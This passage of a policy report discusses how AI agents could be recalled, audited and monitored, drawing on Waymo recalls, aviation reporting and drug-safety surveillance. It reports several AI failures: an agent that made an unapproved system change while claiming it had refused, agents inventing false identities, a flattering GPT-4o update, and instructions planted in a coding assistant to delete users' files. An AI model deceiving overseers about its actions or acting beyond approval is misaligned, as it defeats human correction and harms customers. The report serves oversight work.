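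Waymo had no permanent remedy when the recall began. NHTSA accepted the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) but told the company to file an amended report describing the remedy. A recall can therefore begin before anyone knows how to repair the fault, as long as the operator can keep its cars away from the danger in the meantime.

Limits on where the cars can drive work only if they cover everywhere the fault could matter. One Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, and five more did so on April 19, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix. American Bazaar (2026) reports that on May 18, seven Waymo cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended all freeway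 driving the next day.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the filing | September 22, 2025 | April 20, 2026 | April 11, 2026 |
| First response | Software update | Limits on where and when cars drove | Limits on freeway driving in Phoenix |
| Decision to recall | December 2, 2025 | April 24, 2026 | June 8, 2026 |
| Days from first event to decision | 71 | 4 | 58 |
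| Driving systems recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |

The construction-zone figure comes from NHTSA (2026). The agency didn't have to wait for a crash in any of the three cases, but someone had to see or record what the cars did. The recall didn't fix the construction-zone problem either. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven into construction zones.

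### Would the same process work for agents?

Waymo could carry out these recalls quickly because it owned the whole fleet and knew which software each car was running. The defects were also easy to describe, and people outside the company could see if the behavior happened again. AI agents meet these conditions to very different degrees, depending on who runs them:

| Condition | Agent and model hosted by one developer | Another firm's agent on a hosted model | Downloaded model weights |
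|---|---|---|---|
| One company controls every copy | Yes | No, control is split | No |
| Someone knows which version acted | Yes, if the developer keeps records | Only if both firms keep records | Only the person running it, if anyone |
| The defect is easy to describe | Sometimes | Less often, because the cause may be a combination | Sometimes, but users may have altered the model |
| Outsiders can see it recur | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, though they can test their own copies |

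A developer that hosts both the agent and the model is most like Waymo. It can replace a faulty version for everyone within hours, without waiting for customers to install anything. But unlike Waymo's cars, which Waymo owns, the files the agent changes belong to customers. The developer may be unable to access those files or tell which changes were wrong.

Suppose an airline buys a refund agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's hosted model. The model developer controls the model, the supplier controls the agent's instructions and tools, and the airline has the payment records. If refunds go missing because the model confuses two similarly named tools, none of the three companies can see the whole fault, so none could fill in the equivalent of a recall report without help from the others. The supplier could rename one of the tools, but the model developer wouldn't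 learn which other suppliers had used equally confusing names.

Model weights that people can download are the hardest to recall. The developer can remove them from its website, but it can't delete or update the copies people already have, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Users may also have trained the model further and shared it under a new name. One advantage is that researchers can still run the faulty version years later to see what it does, whereas they may lose access to a hosted model as soon as the developer retires it.

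An agent's defect is also hard to describe in a way that customers can check. A robotaxi's defect can be described clearly, as in "drives past a school bus with its lights flashing." The description "sometimes leaves a payment out of a long ledger" is accurate for an agent, but it could apply to every model on the market. A useful description would have to include the conditions under which the error happens and how much more often it happens than in other versions.

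### Rollback, retirement and security advisories

The quickest remedy for a faulty hosted model is a rollback, in which the developer restores an earlier version. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users posted examples online within days. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

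OpenAI later explained that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. This explanation contains much of what a recall report would, including the version, the dates and the cause. But OpenAI published it voluntarily, and no agency was responsible for checking whether the remedy worked.

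GPT-4o was mostly answering questions, so the case is weak evidence about agents that act. The fault was also unusually easy to detect, because a very large number of people saw it on their screens. If the update had instead made the model leave out one ledger entry in 500, OpenAI would probably have taken much longer to roll it back.

A developer can also retire a model and move its users to another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained, and retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Developers normally retire models for product and cost reasons. They announce a date and recommend a replacement but don't have to mention any defect, so customers have no particular reason to recheck the old model's work.

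Security advisories come closer to recalls, because they normally identify the affected versions and the remedy. In July 2025 an attacker inserted instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released them in version 1.84 of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. It then withdrew that version, released 1.85 and published a bulletin that told customers to upgrade. The company said the instructions hadn't worked because of an error in the code.

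Amazon could name a single bad version, and customers could check whether they had it. Security advisories work less well for ordinary mistakes, which don't give an attacker a way in. An agent that reports refunds it never sent has a serious fault, but a security team may reasonably say it isn't a security flaw.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "withdrawal" stops an AI system in the supply chain from being made available, while a "recall" aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and, where applicable, inform the organizations using it. This duty is one of the delayed high-risk rules, and it wouldn't normally cover a bookkeeping agent.

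The European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. There seems to be no public case of it doing so. A recall, as the Act defines it, applies to the system and not to what the system has already done. If a company disabled a faulty agent, all of the agent's past mistakes could still be in the company's accounts.

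### What a rollback leaves undone

Suppose an airline's refund agent gets an update on June 1. Over the month it handles 10,000 refunds averaging $200, but in 1% of cases it tells the customer that the money is on its way without sending it. The airline notices on July 1 and restores the old version within an hour. From then on the agent sends every refund, but 100 customers are still owed $20,000.

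Restoring a backup of the airline's database from May 31 wouldn't send the missing refunds, and it would erase the airline's records of the 9,900 refunds it had paid. The airline has to find the conversations that the June version handled, compare the refunds promised in them with the ones it sent, and pay any it missed.

Other past actions need other repairs, and some of the harm may be impossible to undo:

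| What the agent did | How to repair it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an entry in a file | Correct it, along with anything people copied or calculated from it | Decisions that people based on the wrong figure |
| Paid the wrong account | Ask the bank or the recipient to return the money | Money that the recipient has already spent |
| Exposed a password | Replace it and check whether anyone used it | Data that an intruder copied |
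| Wrote a security hole into a program | Repair the program and warn its users | Break-ins that happened before the repair |

Files can be particularly hard to repair. If the agent damaged a spreadsheet in March and three employees have worked on it since, restoring the February copy would also undo their work. Somebody has to separate the agent's bad edits from its good ones and from everyone else's. If the company gives this job to another agent, that agent may introduce new mistakes, as Wu's schedule-correcting program did.

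A vehicle recall doesn't repair past harm either. Waymo's update fixed a particular fault in its cars, but if one of them had hit a child, the family would have had to seek compensation separately. This works tolerably well on the road because people generally know when a car has hit them. If a company fixed its agent and waited for victims to come forward, it would compensate few of the customers who had lost a refund without noticing.

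### A recall for agents

An agent recall would therefore have to cover past actions as well as software. It would need roughly the following steps:

1. The company that finds the fault reports the affected versions, the dates they were in use, the tools involved and the conditions under which the error happens.
2. It limits the agent until a remedy is ready, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment. This is the equivalent of keeping robotaxis off roads that might flood.
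3. It notifies everyone who used those versions, including customers who have since left, and tells them how to look for the error.
4. The companies involved trace what the agent did and identify the files, payments and passwords that might be affected. This requires activity logs that identify the version.
5. Whoever holds the affected records corrects them and tells the people who lost money or data.
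6. The company reports how much of the affected work somebody has checked and repaired, and a regulator can reopen the case if the error continues.

Agents differ most from Waymo's cars at step 3. Waymo had nobody to notify because it owned the whole fleet. A model developer would have to notify the suppliers that built agents on its model, which would notify their business customers, which might have to notify the public. Notices would stop at any company that had closed or hadn't kept a list of its customers. For downloaded weights, the developer could only publish a warning and hope users saw it.

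The sixth step also needs a different measure of progress. Carmakers report what share of the recalled vehicles they have repaired. For a hosted agent, the equivalent share would reach 100% as soon as the developer replaced the recalled version, even if nobody had corrected any files. A much more informative measure would be the share of June's refunds that the airline had checked against its bank records.

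To judge the remedy, the regulator would need to know when each error happened, just as NHTSA sorted the school-bus incidents by whether they came before or after the fix.

### Objections

One objection to recalls for agents is that language models occasionally make almost every kind of mistake, so every version would always be under recall. That is a fair criticism of a rule that treats each error as a defect. Vehicle law avoids this problem by using unreasonable risk as the test, which takes judgment to apply. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on a recall. For agents, a regulator could start with errors that a version makes much more often than the previous version did, or that contradict what the company has told customers the agent will do. The regulator would still have to decide how large an increase justifies a recall.

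Checking past work can also cost more than the errors did. If an employee took five minutes to review each of the airline's 10,000 refunds, the job would take about 830 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost over $33,000 to recover $20,000 for customers. A program could cheaply match the airline's promises to its payments, but no such shortcut exists for 10,000 edited contracts. A sensible recall rule would let companies check a sample first and go further only if they found enough errors, although some customers would then never get their money back.

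AI developers might send so many fault notices that customers stop reading them. Carmakers already have this problem, and NHTSA reports that US recalls in 2024 covered more than 35 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Models change far more often than cars, and a business may use agents from a dozen suppliers. It would help to tell customers only about faults that affected work they gave the agent, but the developer would need to know what that work was. Customers who pay for a service that stores none of their data have chosen not to share that information.

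Rolling back an update may bring back security flaws that it fixed and disrupt other customers who have come to rely on the new version. Limiting what the agent can do is often safer, though an airline that switches off automatic refunds will make thousands of customers wait to protect a hundred. Software companies usually fix security faults before describing them because publishing details too early could help attackers, but this reason for delay doesn't apply to most bookkeeping errors.

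Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents. It would discourage them even more from sending a notice to 10,000 customers, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary recalls. Carmakers face the same risk, but the law requires them to report defects, and they can expect penalties if they conceal one. NHTSA can enforce that duty partly because it has other sources of information. It asked Waymo about a recall after a school district documented 19 violations, with video. An agent developer that decided not to report a fault in its customers' ledgers would seldom face a similar inquiry.

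## Ways to find agent harms without waiting for a report

The Austin school district could show that Waymo's cars were passing its buses because it had its own cameras. Users notice some agent errors, and legal duties bring a few more to regulators, but both depend on somebody noticing the error in the first place. A company that wants to find the rest has to look for them:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
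|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | The agent's account of its work and a separate record | A list of mismatches | Errors that appear in both records, or in fields nobody compared |
| Random audit | A random sample of actions and someone able to judge them | An upper limit on the error rate | Most individual errors, and all those the auditor can't recognize |
| Automated monitor | Data on every run | A ranking of runs by how suspicious they look | Failures that look like normal work |
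| Enforced check | A rule that every correct result must satisfy | A checked value, or no value | Wrong values that happen to satisfy the rule |
| Planted faults | Errors that somebody inserted on purpose | The share that the alarms or auditors catch | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |

### Comparing records

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) used reconciliation to measure how often agents do damage. Nine models worked on 20 customer service and IT tasks in a simulated company, over 2,128 runs. A program compared the company's database before and after each run and looked for harmful changes the task didn't allow.

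In one task, the agent had to wait for a committee to approve a change to an IT system. Llama 3.3 70B made the change anyway in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused. Anyone who read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe refusals. The other models that did damage on this task mostly did so openly.

The benchmark that Khurdi built on had its own database checks, but they scored 21 of 58 damaging runs on this task as successes. In those 21 runs, the agent left the change's status alone but altered other fields, such as its description, which the checks didn't cover.

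Khurdi knew exactly what each database should contain, but a company rarely does, so it needs an independent record to check against, such as a bank statement. Even then, an airline that compared only refund amounts would miss a refund for the right amount that went to the wrong customer.

### Random audits

Some work, such as editing a contract, leaves no second record to compare. An auditor can instead pick actions at random and check each one against the original request. If the true error rate is *r* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* actions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

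upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If 300 sampled actions contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free actions. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI research agents, uses the same reasoning at 99% confidence, which raises the sample needed for a 1% bound from about 300 to 459.

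The agent in the earlier example takes 200,000 actions a month and does harm once in 10,000, or 20 times a month. A sample of 300 actions would contain no harms 97% of the time, and the 1% bound would still be consistent with up to 2,000 harms a month. At five minutes an action, checking 300 takes 25 hours and checking 30,000 takes 2,500. Audits can therefore catch common errors quickly, but ruling out rare ones takes far longer. A company can use its auditing hours better by sampling large payments more heavily than small ones, as long as it calculates a separate rate for each group.

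These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor recognizes only a share *d* of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*n* × *d*):

| Share of errors the auditor recognizes | Bound after 300 clean actions | Clean actions needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 50,000 |
| 20% | 5% | 150,000 |

An auditor who finds one strange refund will want to look at similar ones. This is a good way to find errors, but it makes the sample non-random, so the formula no longer applies. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers statistical tests that stay valid when auditors choose each case in light of earlier ones and stop whenever they like. The results still depend on how good the auditor is at finding failures.

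Companies can also test an agent before they use it, but a single test of each task can easily miss damage. No task in Khurdi's experiment led to damage on every run. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that did damage in the main set, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of its 32 attempts at the approval task, so a tester would need about 18 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing damage. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so tests on ordinary work would probably need many more attempts.

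### Monitors and rare failures

An automated monitor can examine every run, which no auditor has the resources to do. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested one on 660 simulated airline and retail conversations. Their monitor measures how much the model's internal activity at each step differs from its usual activity in successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure.

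Given one failed run and one successful run, the monitor rated the failed one more suspicious 79% of the time. Picking the run with more steps was right 72% of the time, because failed runs tended to be longer. In a separate comparison limited to failures without any tool error, the monitor was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another simple pattern inflates the scores of programs that try to name the step where a run went wrong. In most of the failures, the agent gave up, and the benchmark's labels put the mistake at the point where it did so, usually the last step. On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on such a rule instead of its raw accuracy.

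Even a monitor with real skill produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. A version that also used the text of the conversation and tool errors caught 63.2% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. Applied to 10,000 runs, those rates give:

| | If 5% of runs fail | If 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 500 | 100 |
| Failed runs flagged | 316 | 63 |
| Successful runs flagged | 950 | 990 |
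| Share of flags that are real failures | 25% | 6% |

In the 1% case, staff would review 1,053 runs and find 63 failures. Reviewing the same number at random would find about 11, so the monitor is still useful for deciding what to check, as Advani's word-counting classifiers were. But the monitor would miss 37 failures, which would remain among the runs that nobody reviews.

The rates of 63.2% and 10% come from only 165 runs of a small, old model, so they are a rough guide at best. A company that rents a hosted model usually can't see its internal activity. Naagarajan and Streif add that an operator could use a monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them, and they recommend keeping the alerts as part of the audit trail.

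### Withholding doubtful values

A warning does little good if the agent uses the wrong value anyway. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a system that can withhold a value from the agent. It runs in the harness, the code that runs the agent's tool calls.

Suppose an agent queries a catalog for the number of frozen liver tissue samples. The catalog doesn't recognize the name of the "frozen" filter, so it ignores the filter and returns the count of all liver samples, 120, with no error. SilentGuard then requests two more counts, one of liver samples that are *not* frozen and one of all liver samples. The frozen and unfrozen counts should add up to the total. But the catalog ignores the filter again and returns 120 for both new counts, so the frozen and unfrozen counts add up to 240 instead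 of 120. SilentGuard repeats the check once. If it fails again, the agent gets a message that the count could not be verified, without the number.

Dip and colleagues planted faults like this in a test catalog and ran seven open-weight models on it:

| Protection | Wrong answers | Correct answers | No number given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warning, plus permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
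| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

A warning without that permission left 70.1% of answers wrong. With permission, 0% to 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model. With SilentGuard, no model got more than 4% wrong.

SilentGuard's main drawback is that it mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. If a quarter of the tasks hit a fault, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. SilentGuard didn't change accuracy when the catalog worked properly, but its checks require extra queries, and in runs with faults it used more tokens than having a second model judge the results.

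SilentGuard did less well on six kinds of fault that the researchers devised after designing it. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct ones also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. A simpler check may be enough for some faults. When the researchers gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real research databases, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but checking each request against the database's published list of filters did just as well.

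A similar rule in accounting is that the opening balance plus money in, minus money out, equals the closing balance. This rule catches a missing payment only if the closing balance comes from the bank.

### Testing the alarms

If an alarm stays silent for months, there may be nothing wrong, or the alarm may be broken. Wu found the 67 empty checks only by breaking a rule on purpose. Wu also tried 16 ways of damaging the system, ten based on past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The defenses missed at least one at first and caught all 16 after Wu added more checks.

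*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults in communication between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes one way to create them. A small program sits between an agent and its tools, its model or other agents, and causes faults where and when the tester chooses. It might delay another agent's reply by 15 seconds or send a task to the wrong agent. The tester then checks whether the system's monitoring data reveal the fault.

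Planted errors can test people too. If a company adds 50 wrong entries to a copy of its ledger and the auditors find 30, they recognize about 60% of errors like those, though with a sample this small the true figure could be from 45% to 74%. The company can use this figure to correct the bound from a random audit. If it waits for its ordinary checks to find the planted entries, it can also estimate the detection probability and delay, which it can't work out from known harms alone. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as they may be, these estimates will be too optimistic.

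### Activity logs and agent identifiers

Someone who finds an error needs to know what caused it and what else the same agent changed. A useful log would record the old and new values and who requested or approved each change, in addition to the inputs, outputs and versions that Ezell and colleagues list. The agent should not be able to edit this log. Wu eventually worked out why the backups were failing by reading the operating system's own log.

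An agent identifier would work like a license plate. Each running agent would have a unique code traceable to its operator, and a supplier who received a strange payment could quote the code in a complaint. The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, should attach the code, because agents in AISI's tests invented false identities. Someone running a downloaded model could still leave the code out.

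Organizations need to keep logs until their slowest check is finished, which can mean 14 months or more if that check is an annual audit. But full logs contain customers' messages, addresses and sometimes passwords. The GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than necessary and often gives people a right to have it deleted. One compromise would be to delete conversations after 90 days but keep a short index of which version changed which record, and when, for two years. The airline in the earlier example could then find every booking that the faulty June version had handled, but not what the agent had promised each customer. Even an index can be sensitive, since it may show that someone has a record at a particular clinic.

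### Aviation's near-miss reports

An employee who stops an agent from making a wrong payment has seen a near miss that the rest of the industry could learn from. Aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year. Two analysts read each report within five working days.

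People report partly because reporting protects them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives fines and license suspensions for a person who reports an accidental violation within ten days, if the violation involved no crime or accident and the person had no violations in the previous five years. NASA removes names from the reports and destroys the originals. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run the system because pilots would be reluctant to trust the agency that punishes them.

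NASA has no power to fix hazards itself, so the system sends safety alerts to organizations that can. It had sent 7,436 by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. The alerts are good evidence that the reports reveal hazards, but they don't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

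Reports can also go unused. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, FlightGlobal reports. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concluded that the FAA had not analyzed such data sufficiently or acted in time.

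Agents lack most of what makes aviation's reporting system work. A pilot or controller usually notices a near miss in the air, while an agent may work for hours with nobody watching. Pilots also have licenses to protect, so they value the FAA's waiver, but an office worker who approved an agent's bad edit is more likely to fear an employer than a regulator. If a similar system for agents destroyed the original reports, it would first have to record the agent's version, or nobody could warn other users of that version.

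### Searching health records

Voluntary reports work less well for drug side effects, because a patient or doctor may not realize that a drug caused the problem. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Obvious harm can go unreported too. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction.

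The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that the public outcry led to a 2007 law requiring the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to search health data for such risks. The resulting Sentinel System relies mainly on insurance claims, which show who received a drug and what treatment they needed later. Analysts can compare those patients with similar people who took something else, even if nobody suspected the drug at the time.

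The FDA counts 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. But the system has mostly been useful for testing suspicions that came from elsewhere. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 possible drug risks identified between 1986 and 2019. Only 2.9% were based on population health data, and most of those analyses followed up a concern from another source. When the FDA searched Sentinel for unexpected effects of three drugs, it found no new risks, possibly because there were none to find.

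A similar search for agent harms would need what health insurers already have: records of who was exposed to what and what happened afterwards, with standard codes for both. Few businesses record which version of an agent handled each transaction, and there is no common code for a missing refund. If 20 airlines counted how many refunds each version promised and how many of those they paid, a regulator could see that 1% of one version's promised refunds went unpaid, compared with 0.01% of another's. The regulator wouldn't need customers' names, but the counts would still miss errors that didn't appear in the airlines' own records.

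### Who would pay and who would have access

A company has reason to pay for checks that protect its own money. It has much less reason to look for overcharges that benefit it, or to help find a fault that mainly affects other companies, so someone else would have to fund that work.

The FAA pays for aviation's reporting system. An older InvestigateWest article reported that the system's funding had been flat since 1997 while reports increased, and that staff fully processed only 20% of them. Fees from drug companies help support Sentinel, and the FDA notes that the industry has raised questions about data access, transparency and whether the funding can last. AI developers could pay a fee based on how many actions their agents take. Regulators would then also get the exposure figures they now lack, but the fee would miss agents that people run on downloaded models.

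In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend that an independent body receive mandatory, voluntary and public reports of AI incidents, that a separate agency investigate the serious ones, and that governments explore automatic data collection. The investigating agency would also need a clear right to the data. The Washington Examiner reports that after the Washington collision, the FAA's air traffic organization declined to give crash investigators detailed safety data because it was concerned about duplicating work.

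For agents, businesses could keep the full records and send a regulator only counts, which the regulator could check against the records during an investigation. Developers would need descriptions of their models' errors, and the public could see error rates for each version. Independent researchers would need some of the underlying logs to check those rates. Dip and colleagues also tested SilentGuard with three GPT-5.6 models on drug company Genentech's internal platform, where wrong answers fell from 70.2% to 0.5%. Company policy bars them from releasing the logs, so outsiders can't check those results against the logs.
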